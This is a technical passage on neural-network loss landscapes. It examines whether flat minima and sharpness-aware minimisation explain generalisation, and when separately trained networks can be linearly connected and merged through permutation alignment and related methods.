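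### What a PAC-Bayes bound says

Flatness also appears in proofs. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the test loss of a network whose weights are partly random. Before seeing the data, we choose a distribution $P$ over weights. After training, we choose another distribution $Q$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{test}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{train}}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

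The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and so how much the choice of weights depended on the data. If $P$ is a Gaussian centred at zero and $Q$ is a Gaussian centred at the trained weights, the first term on the right is the training loss plus random-direction sharpness. The KL term is smaller when $Q$ is wide relative to the size of the trained weights. At a flat minimum, we can widen $Q$ without raising the first term much, which gives a lower upper bound on the test loss.

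Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derive a version for a single network with $D$ weights:

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta) \le \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\Delta) + \sqrt{\frac{D\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{D}}\big)^2\Big) + 4\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \tilde O(1)}{n-1}}.$$

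The maximum is the training loss plus worst-direction sharpness. The term with $D$ grows with the number of weights and the length of the weight vector, and falls as the radius $\rho$ grows. The term with $\delta$ grows as the bound is required to hold with higher probability, and $\tilde O(1)$ stands for smaller remaining terms. These three terms are divided by the number of examples. The theorem also assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the weights doesn't lower the test loss on average, which is plausible at the end of training but not at every point.

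The bound gives a reason to look for wide regions of low loss, but it doesn't show that the flatter of two networks has the lower test loss, because an upper bound can be smaller for the network that does worse. The bound is also very loose for realistic networks. Foret and colleagues note in their proof that it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, whenever $\|\theta\|^2 > \rho^2(e^{4n/D}-1)$. With a million weights ($D$) and 50,000 examples ($n$), avoiding this requires a radius $\rho$ more than twice the length of the whole weight vector. A ball that large contains the network with all weights at zero, which ignores its input, so the maximum loss within the ball is large too. In practice, Foret and colleagues mostly use a radius of about 0.05.

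Andriushchenko and colleagues add that a quantity's appearance in a generalisation bound is weak evidence that lower values go with better generalisation. The VC dimension, a classical measure of how many patterns a family of models can fit, also appears in such bounds, yet real networks with a higher VC dimension typically generalise better.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues used their bound to motivate sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which tries to minimise the highest loss within a radius $\rho$ of the weights. One step of training works as follows.

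1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta + \rho g/\|g\|$. To first order, this is the worst nearby point.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at that point.
4. Return to $\theta$ and take an ordinary descent step with the new gradient.

In the bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.1, suppose the weights are at $(0.1, 1)$, where the gradient is $(1, 0.1)$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the uphill step leads to about $(0.15, 1.005)$, where the gradient is $(1.5, 0.1005)$. SAM's descent step is therefore 50% longer along the sharp direction and 0.5% longer along the flat one.

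The training objective can also change which minimum is preferable. Suppose one minimum has loss 0 and curvature 10, giving a worst nearby loss of 0.0125, and another has loss 0.01 and curvature 0.1, giving a worst nearby loss of 0.0101. The first is better under ordinary training, which minimises the loss itself, while the second is better under SAM, which minimises the worst nearby loss.

SAM needs two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as long. SAM still cut the error of a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 2.7%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. It also made training much more robust to wrong labels. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly changed, SGD reached 26.2% accuracy on the clean test set and SAM reached 77.9%.

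The largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it, so SAM found flatter minima by this measure. But several results cast doubt on whether this is why it works. Taking five uphill steps instead of one finds nearby points with higher loss, and so approximates the objective better, yet the error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 2.77%. Adding the second-order terms that SAM omits from its gradient made results worse. SAM also generalised better when each uphill step used only a few examples, although the bound concerns the sharpness of the loss on the whole training set.

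### Flat networks that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, ask separately whether the flattest networks generalise and whether networks trained with SAM do. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. They train small ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 100 examples and measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

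If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to the unit's input), every flattest network that fits the training data generalises, provided there are somewhat more training examples than numbers in each input. SAM finds such a network. With biases, a flattest network may fail to generalise. One of the flattest networks has a separate hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example, so the network outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs. Another has four active units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is correct on every input.

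The two networks are equally flat because of what the trace measures. With squared error and a perfect fit, it is

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2,$$

so it depends only on how the outputs at the training inputs respond to changes in the weights. Suppose that one unit is active on an input, with activation $h$ and outgoing weight $a$, and that $ah$ equals the label $\pm 1$. Let $x'$ be the input with a 1 added for the bias. Then the squared gradient is $a^2\|x'\|^2 + h^2$, which is at least $2\|x'\|$, and both networks reach this minimum by balancing $a$ and $h$. The trace is $4\sqrt{31} \approx 22.3$ for each. What the network does between the training points doesn't enter the calculation.

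In the experiments with biases, SAM found a flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but that network generalised much worse, and its test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 passes over the data. This fits Wen and colleagues' expectation that SAM works exactly when flatness implies generalisation, but they then found an exception. When the network also normalises its hidden activations to a fixed length, some of the flattest networks still memorise the training data, yet SAM finds one that generalises almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must determine which of the flattest networks SAM finds. The networks and task are toys, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that minimum sharpness guarantees generalisation.

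### Learning rate and batch size as common causes

Sharpness and test error could be strongly correlated without either affecting the other, because the learning rate and batch size influence both.

For the learning rate, part of the link to sharpness is the stability limit from the bowl with two weights. Gradient descent can only settle where

$$\lambda_{\max} < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

A learning rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200, and a rate of 0.1 allows curvatures up to 20. For optimisers that rescale each weight's step, the same limit applies to the Hessian after rescaling. If a high learning rate improves test error for a reason unrelated to flatness, such as the features the network learns early in training, the networks with the lowest test error will also be the flattest. A plot of test error against flatness will then seem to support the theory.

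Batch size matters through the noise scale. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, model late training as a random walk that can settle in any of several basins. In their model, the probability of being in basin $i$ is

$$P(i) \propto e^{-F_i/\tau}, \qquad F_i = L(\theta_i) + \frac{\tau}{2}\log\det H_i,$$

where $L(\theta_i)$ is the loss at the bottom of the basin and the temperature $\tau$ is proportional to learning rate divided by batch size. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, so it also counts, up to a constant, the precision in the description-length argument.

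When training can end in either a deep, narrow basin or a shallow, wide one, more noise makes the wide basin more likely. In an example with one weight, the narrow basin has loss 0 and curvature 100, and the wide basin has loss 0.01 and curvature 1. At noise level $\tau$, the odds in favour of the wide basin are $10\,e^{-0.01/\tau}$ to 1. Training ends there 79% of the time at $\tau = 0.01$, but only 6% of the time at $\tau = 0.002$.

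Zhou and colleagues see this trade-off when they pretrain language models with 170 million weights. After 20,480 steps, models trained with batches of 0.49 million tokens sat in wider basins than models trained with batches of 7.8 million tokens. The sharper models had lower loss on held-out text, but they had also read about 16 times as much text. A cleaner test of the noise scale compared ways of changing it during training. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 all gave nearly identical loss curves, but dividing the learning rate by 4 alone gave a different curve.

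The experiments support the role of the ratio better than they support the formula. The derivation assumes tiny learning rates and positive curvature in every direction, but real networks have many directions with zero curvature, which would make the log-determinant infinite. The evidence that small batches widen the basin comes from plots along one random direction, which can miss the sharpest directions.

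The noise scale also offers another way to interpret the large-batch experiments. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size keeps the ratio between them constant, and this change made large batches work on ImageNet. Flatness may be why this helped, or it may have been only a by-product. The noise scale also affects which networks can be merged, as discussed later with separately trained models.

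### Tests on many networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to account for common causes by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings, including learning rate, batch size, depth and width, and trained every network to the same training loss. They then checked how well 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap.

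Jiang and colleagues' basic score is Kendall's rank correlation. For each pair of networks, they check whether the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. The score is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. A measure can score well for uninteresting reasons. For example, a measure that ranked networks by depth, and ranked those of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. They therefore also compute the correlation among networks that differ in a single setting, and average this over all the settings. The depth measure's score then falls to 0.11.

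Measures based on sharpness predicted the generalisation gap best overall, which is probably the strongest correlational evidence for flatness. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some had a correlation with the wrong sign. But measures of gradient noise and training speed also predicted the gap, as one would expect if the training settings explain much of the correlation.

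Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reanalyses 24 measures of this kind by their performance in their worst environment, where an environment is a particular change to the training set-up. Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction. On the house numbers alone, though, some measures were reliable in 90% of environments. *Position* (2025) also concludes that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

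Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the test to transformers and larger datasets, using adaptive sharpness so that rescaling couldn't explain the results. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness didn't distinguish the networks with low error from those with high error. When sharpness wasn't corrected for the networks' confidence, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

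The next experiment used 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness didn't identify the best networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On three shifted test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, the sharper networks consistently had lower error. The likely explanation is again the learning rate. A low learning rate changes the pretrained features less, and those features work better on unfamiliar images because they were learned from a much larger dataset. A low learning rate also went with higher sharpness in these networks, as it does in training from scratch. But here the low learning rate works better, so the correlation between sharpness and error changes sign.

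### Sharper networks that do better

For each of ten random seeds, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the same network with the same starting weights and the same order of data, varying only whether they used weight decay, augmentation and SAM. They measured accuracy, accuracy on images with added noise, compression and other corruptions, and calibration error, which is the average difference between how confident the network is and how often it is right. In the results below, for an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, higher values of the last two measures mean sharper minima.

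| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

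The flattest networks performed worst. SAM increased sharpness by both of these measures, and the sharpest networks in the table were the most accurate, the best calibrated and the most robust to corruptions. But sharper networks weren't always more accurate. Weight decay, for example, doubled the Fisher–Rao norm and left accuracy unchanged. SAM alone made networks slightly flatter and more accurate on a harder dataset with 200 classes, and SAM with a very small radius of 0.0025 did the same on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.5 gave the highest Fisher–Rao norm of all the radii tested, and accuracy fell to 62.9%.

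Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points, varying the gap between the rings. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but networks trained with narrower gaps reached sharper minima.

Confidence could explain much of the result in the table. The plain networks had a training loss of about 0.0001, so they predicted every training label with near certainty, and sharpness shrinks as confidence grows. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. This curvature is about 0.0001 at a loss of 0.0001 and 0.086 at a loss of 0.1, which is roughly 860 times as large. The reported gaps imply that the augmented networks misclassified 1% to 2% of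 their training images. If the sharpness figures are for the same images, their training loss was at least 70 times that of the plain networks. A fairer comparison would match the training losses or normalise the scores.

This weakens the case that sharpness is good, but it doesn't restore the case for flatness. In another experiment, networks trained on completely random labels had a relative flatness of 47, far below the 2,903 of the augmented networks. Lower values mean flatter minima, so selecting for flatness by this measure would favour the networks that had learned nothing useful.

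### Comparisons within one recipe

A defender of flatness can reply that most of these failures come from pooling networks that aren't comparable. Suppose plain training produces two networks with sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 27% and 29%, and training with augmentation produces two with sharpness 100 and 200 and errors of 9% and 11%. The flatter network has the lower error within each training method, but across all four networks, error tends to fall as sharpness rises. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that it can arise when studies of sharpness combine architectures or training settings.

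Some evidence suggests that the link between flatness and generalisation depends on how the networks were trained. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among networks trained with the same augmentation, flatter ones clearly had lower test error. Across all the groups, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' data, flatness was associated with a small generalisation gap among unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

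However, the groups in the CIFAR-10 experiment contained different learning rates and SAM radii, and within each group a higher learning rate went with lower sharpness. The correlation may therefore reflect a benefit of high learning rates on this task, with sharpness merely tracking the learning rate. Vision transformers in the same experiment showed no strong positive correlation, even within groups. Without a correction for confidence, the sharper ones tended to have lower test error (a correlation of −0.68).

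The strictest comparison varies only the random seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, so sharpness had little variation to predict. On one set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts, their error ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04.

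## When two networks share a basin

Sharpness describes the loss around a single network. The average of two networks is the midpoint between them in weight space, so its loss depends on the loss surface between them.

### Barriers and paths

The loss barrier between two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ is

$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda) L(\theta_B) \Big].$$

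At each point on the line, the bracket is the loss minus the value we would get by interpolating between the losses of the endpoints. It is zero at both ends, so the barrier is never negative. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. They are mode connected if any path of low loss joins them, straight or curved. (A mode is a minimum that training has found.)

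Two networks can be mode connected without being linearly mode connected, even when they compute the same function. In the earlier example, where the network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ with a target of 1, the networks at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have zero loss. The curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$ joins them at zero loss, but their average, $(5.5, 0.55)$, multiplies its input by 3.025 and has a loss of 2.05. No low-loss path joins $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, because every path between them crosses $w_1 = 0$, where the output is zero and the loss is 0.5.

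People usually say that two networks share a basin when they are linearly mode connected, meaning that the barrier along the straight line between their weights is close to zero. The usage is loose, partly because there is no fixed threshold for "close". Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2019) ignore any rise in error below 2 percentage points. Some papers also measure the barrier in loss and others in classification error, and a pair can pass one test and fail the other.

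The word "basin" also suggests a region that several networks can share, but a clear line involves only two. Suppose the loss is $x^2y^2$ and three networks sit at $A = (2, 0)$, $B = (0, 0)$ and $C = (0, 2)$. The loss is zero along the lines from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, but it is 1 halfway between $A$ and $C$. Even if the lines between all three pairs are clear, the average of the three networks can have a high loss. For example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of three networks in a weight average, and let the loss be $27abc$. The loss is then zero on all three sides of the triangle but 1 at the equal average. Anyone who wants to average three or more networks therefore has to test that average directly.

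### Curved paths between separate runs

In 2018, two groups independently found low-loss paths between networks trained from different random weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues held the two trained networks fixed and trained only the bend in a path between them. They tried two kinds of path, one made of two straight segments and the other a smooth curve. Each training step picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. The table gives the highest test error along each path for several convolutional networks.

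| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

With ten classes, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. The two-segment paths did nearly as well as the curves, except on the wide ResNet, where the error peaked at 10.4%. The paths were mostly 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as the straight line. Training the bend again from a different seed put it somewhere else, so the paths aren't unique.

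Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics to find low-loss paths between two trained networks. They connected the two with a chain of intermediate networks, moved each one downhill in loss but only perpendicular to the chain, and added more networks where the loss was still high. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the training loss was 0.016 at the endpoints and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the training loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.043 to 0.298 and its test error from 30.3% to 32.4%. Wider and deeper networks tended to have lower barriers.

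Draxler and colleagues conclude that the minima form a single connected region of low loss. If "basin" meant only a connected region, nearly all of these networks would share one, and knowing that two networks share a basin would not help us predict whether we can average them. The average of two of these networks lies on the straight line between them, where the error is close to that of guessing. Joining a curved path from $A$ to $B$ with one from $B$ to $C$ gives a path from $A$ to $C$, and its highest loss is the larger of the two paths' highest losses. Two straight lines joined this way generally do not form a straight line.

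Connectivity in accuracy alone means even less. Garipov and colleagues point out that shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network towards zero, with the biases scaled to match, doesn't change which class gets the highest score. This holds for networks without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal. We can therefore always shrink one network almost to zero and grow the other back, and accuracy never falls below that of the less accurate network. The loss rises a lot along this path because the predictions become almost uniform. Garipov and colleagues' own paths keep the loss low too, and the networks along them make different predictions from the endpoints.

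### Splitting one training run

Frankle and colleagues asked how much training two networks must share to end up linearly connected. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and different augmentation. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. The table shows the earliest split after which the test error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line.

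| Network | Data | Split | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | At the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies were trained separately from the start, the error along the line between their trained weights rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, even though the copies had identical initial weights. Networks of realistic size therefore need more than a shared initialisation to end up in the same basin, and brief shared training is often enough.

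Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain why they share a basin. To test this on the two CIFAR-10 networks, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after the split and trained the copies for the full number of steps. The barriers were the same as before, so the state of the network at the split matters more than the training time left.

This is probably why fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model usually share a basin. The copies share a very long pretraining run and split only at its end. Fine-tuning also tends to be short and to use a low learning rate, so the copies stay close together, where the loss is closer to convex. A convex loss has no barrier on the line between any two points.

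The evidence doesn't fully support this inference, because Frankle and colleagues kept training their copies on the same data, whereas fine-tuned copies may learn different tasks. They do cite an experiment in which small networks with the same initial weights ended up linearly connected after training on separate parts of MNIST. But a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues found barriers between some fine-tuned networks.

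### Swapped hidden units

A shared start also keeps the hidden units in the same order. Two networks trained from different random weights may learn much the same features but store them in different units, and then the weight average mixes unrelated features. Take a network with two hidden ReLU units,

$$f(x) = a_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + a_2 \max(0, w_2 x),$$

with input weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, -1)$ and output weights $(a_1, a_2) = (1, -1)$. The first unit handles positive inputs and the second negative ones, and together they compute $f(x) = x$. Swapping the two units gives input weights $(-1, 1)$ and output weights $(-1, 1)$, and the network still computes $x$. But the average of the two networks has only zero weights, so it outputs 0 for every input. At a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from one to the other, the output is $(1 - 2\lambda)^2 x$, so it has already fallen to $x/4$ a quarter of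 the way along.

A spare unit makes a curved path between the two networks possible. Draxler and colleagues describe this method for a small network that computes exclusive-or, and it also works here. A third unit starts with an output weight of zero. Its input weight changes to 1, and then the first unit's output weight gradually moves to it. The output stays at $x$ throughout. The first unit now has no effect on the output, so its input weight can change to $-1$ and it can replace the second unit in the same way. The second unit then replaces the third. This may partly explain why wide networks have such flat paths between them.

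Every hidden layer with $d$ units has $d!$ equivalent orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports about $10^{3498}$ orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and $10^{55109}$ for a 50-layer ResNet. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that these orderings account for nearly all the barriers between separately trained networks, provided the networks are wide enough. In the version given in *Git Re-Basin*, most solutions found by SGD belong to a set of networks whose units can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of them.

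The proven results are much narrower than the conjecture. Entezari and colleagues' theorem covers pairs of wide, untrained two-layer networks with random weights. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies linear networks, which have no ReLU, and assumes their weight matrices are invertible. The minima of these networks can form separate pieces, and reordering the units is enough to connect them by low-loss paths, though not necessarily straight ones.

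### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues look for an ordering that brings one network into the basin of another. Their fastest method, weight matching, looks for the reordering $\pi$ that puts the second network's weights as close as possible to the first's:

$$\min_\pi \|\theta_A - \pi(\theta_B)\|^2.$$

In the example with two units, the distance between the networks is 4 before the swap and 0 after it. With one hidden layer, finding the order of units that minimizes this distance is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and fast algorithms can solve it exactly. With more hidden layers, the problem becomes NP-hard because reordering one layer also changes the weights into the next. The algorithm therefore works on one layer at a time.

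1. Start with the units of the second network in their original order.
2. Pick a layer, hold the order of all other layers fixed, and find the best order for this one.
3. Repeat for the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

This usually takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. A second method matches units whose activations are similar on the training data. A third method trains the ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint, and it gives the lowest barriers but takes far more computation.

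Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to remove the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST and between very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. They were the first to show a zero barrier between separately trained ResNets. A barrier remained between ResNets of standard width, and on ImageNet they reduced the barrier by at most 67%. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much larger loss of performance from merging than the original experiments did.

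These failures don't refute the conjecture, because the algorithm may have missed a suitable ordering. There are too many orderings to check, and Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for realistic networks. They did construct a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, but SGD didn't produce them. So if the conjecture is true, it must depend partly on how SGD trains networks and not only on the architecture.

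A reordering that works for one pair of networks may not work for other pairs. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair may need its own reordering, from a strong form, in which a single reordering of each network removes the barriers between all pairs. Nearly all the evidence is for the weak form, but averaging three or more networks requires at least the strong one. To test the strong form, they trained three networks, aligned $A$ and $B$ separately to $C$, and measured the barrier between $A$ and $B$. This barrier shrank as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when they aligned $A$ and $B$ directly.

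In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues found that one reordering can align two whole training runs. They aligned two VGG-16 networks at the end of training and applied the same reordering to all the earlier checkpoints. The error barrier was 3 to 8 points throughout training, compared with about 70 points between the trained networks without alignment.

To merge larger groups of networks, Crisostomi maps them all into one common ordering at the same time, so no single network has to serve as the reference. Aligning $A$ to $B$ and then $B$ to $C$ therefore gives the same matching as aligning $A$ to $C$ directly.

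### Activations that shrink

Some of the barrier that remains after matching is a fault of scale. In the first layer, each unit of the merged network receives exactly the average of the signals that the two original units receive. If those signals have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1 + \rho}{2},$$

which is lower than $\sigma^2$ unless the match is perfect. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation falls by about 11%. If this happened in each of ten layers, only a third of the signal's original spread would remain at the end. The later layers would then receive inputs much weaker than those they were trained on, and the outputs would vary too little from one input to another.

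REPAIR, a method that Jordan and colleagues published in 2023, corrects this variance collapse. After the two networks are matched and averaged, it shifts and rescales each hidden unit's signal so that its mean and standard deviation on the training data equal the averages of the original networks' values. Unlike weight matching, this step needs data. Networks with batch normalisation need a similar correction anyway, because they store the mean and variance of each unit's signal, and the stored values are wrong for a merged network. Garipov and colleagues recomputed these values for each network they tested along their curves.

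A barrier on the raw line can therefore arise because the networks' features clash, as in the swapped pair, or because the features remain but at the wrong strength, which is easy to fix.

### Width without reordering

If a network is wide enough, fixing the scale may suffice. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged separately trained networks without reordering their neurons. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the averaged network lost relative to the originals, with and without weight matching.

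| Network and width | Data | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16× | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, 16× | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching made the average worse in three of the four cases, although the results varied considerably between pairs of networks. Putting the units in random order before averaging did not make it worse.

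The test loss of the merged networks stayed well above that of the originals, even at widths where the accuracy was about the same. These loss barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.09 when Ito and colleagues multiplied all the output scores by a single constant. This correction, called temperature calibration, changes the probabilities but not the predicted classes. Whether these networks share a basin thus depends on whether we allow the calibration.

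This is possible because two wide networks can use different hidden units. Suppose the network that computes $x$ has four hidden units. Network $A$ uses the first two, with input and output weights both equal to $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, and network $B$ uses the last two, with weights $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. The average has weights $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ in both layers and computes $x/2$. The weights of $A$ and $B$ don't cancel, and doubling the output restores $x$ exactly. In general, if the networks don't interfere, the activations in layer $\ell$ of the merged network are $2^{1-\ell}$ times the average of the originals' activations. The merged network then predicts the same classes as an ensemble of the two.

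Real networks don't use separate units so neatly. It is enough that each network's activations have no effect when passed through the other's next layer, which Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality. This is possible when the weight matrices have low rank, meaning they respond to only a few input directions. Weight decay encourages low rank, and the effect disappeared when weight decay was weaker.

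*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) reorders units with the opposite aim from Git Re-Basin. Weight matching aligns similar units, whereas this method chooses the order in which the two networks interfere least. It needs much less width. For VGG-11 at its standard width on CIFAR-10, the original networks had an accuracy of 86.7%. Plain averaging gave 60.9%, weight matching 80.4% and the new method 87.1%. On MNIST, where weight matching already preserved the full accuracy, the new method was slightly worse.

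Because the networks don't have to resemble each other, the method can also merge networks trained on different data. Ito and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, with each of the five outputs standing for one class from each group. They then reordered one network and added the weights instead of averaging them, to keep the signals from shrinking. The merged network correctly classified 83.3% of the combined test images, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in this setting.

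The line between two networks can be free of loss barriers either because they have nearly the same features in the same units or because they have different features that don't interfere with each other. The experiments on the second case cover only small image datasets.

### Fixing the order in advance

Another approach is to build a network in which swapping two units generally changes the function. For example, we can fix some of the weights at random values, with a different pattern for each unit. In practice, some of these designs lead to networks that average well without any matching, and others don't.

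*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) explains the difference by the inputs that a layer receives. Suppose one unit can't see the first pixel of an image, but the second pixel is always $\varepsilon$ times the first. The unit can still compute any function of the first pixel by giving the second a weight $1/\varepsilon$ times as large. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the weight is no larger, and the unit can swap roles with one that sees the first pixel, even though the architecture breaks the symmetry between them. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the unit needs a weight of 10 where the other needs a weight of 1. Weight decay penalizes the larger weight, so separate training runs will tend to assign the feature to the same unit.

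Bürgin and colleagues call units identifiable if independent runs consistently give them the same features. They measure how large a unit's weights must be, at minimum, to produce a given feature, and they show that layers from separate runs can be merged without alignment when their units are identifiable. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model may also keep the same features in the same units, since each unit starts with a role that would take large changes to reassign.

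Mixture-of-experts models can also have their experts reordered. Such a model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each input. The output is a weighted sum over all the experts or only the few with the highest scores. Two models may order their experts differently, so averaging them can combine experts that handle different inputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that, apart from special cases, the gate has only two symmetries: reordering the experts along with their scores, and adding the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output. The hidden units within each expert can also be reordered. After matching separately trained models, Tran and colleagues found low-loss lines between them for several types of gate and several datasets.

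### One line on one dataset

Whether there is a barrier between two networks depends on the dataset. Suppose two networks both compute $x_1 + x_2$ correctly. They use identical units for $x_1$, but the pair of units that handles $x_2$ is swapped in one of them. If $x_2$ is zero in all the test data, every network on the line between them has zero loss, so the data don't reveal a barrier. On inputs with $x_2 = 1$, both original networks are still right, but the midpoint ignores $x_2$ and has a loss of 0.5.

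Two networks can share a basin on one dataset but not on another, even when the datasets are a training set and a test set from the same source. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, copies of Inception-v3 that split after 16% of training had no barrier between them on the test set, but a barrier remained on the training set for every split they tried. Results could differ more on data from a different distribution.

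The formula also subtracts the losses of the endpoints, so a barrier of zero doesn't mean that the loss is low. Two networks that both fail on photographs from a new hospital scanner can have no barrier between them there, and their average may fail too. A barrier of zero also doesn't show that either network is in a flat minimum, since it measures the loss along only one direction in weight space.

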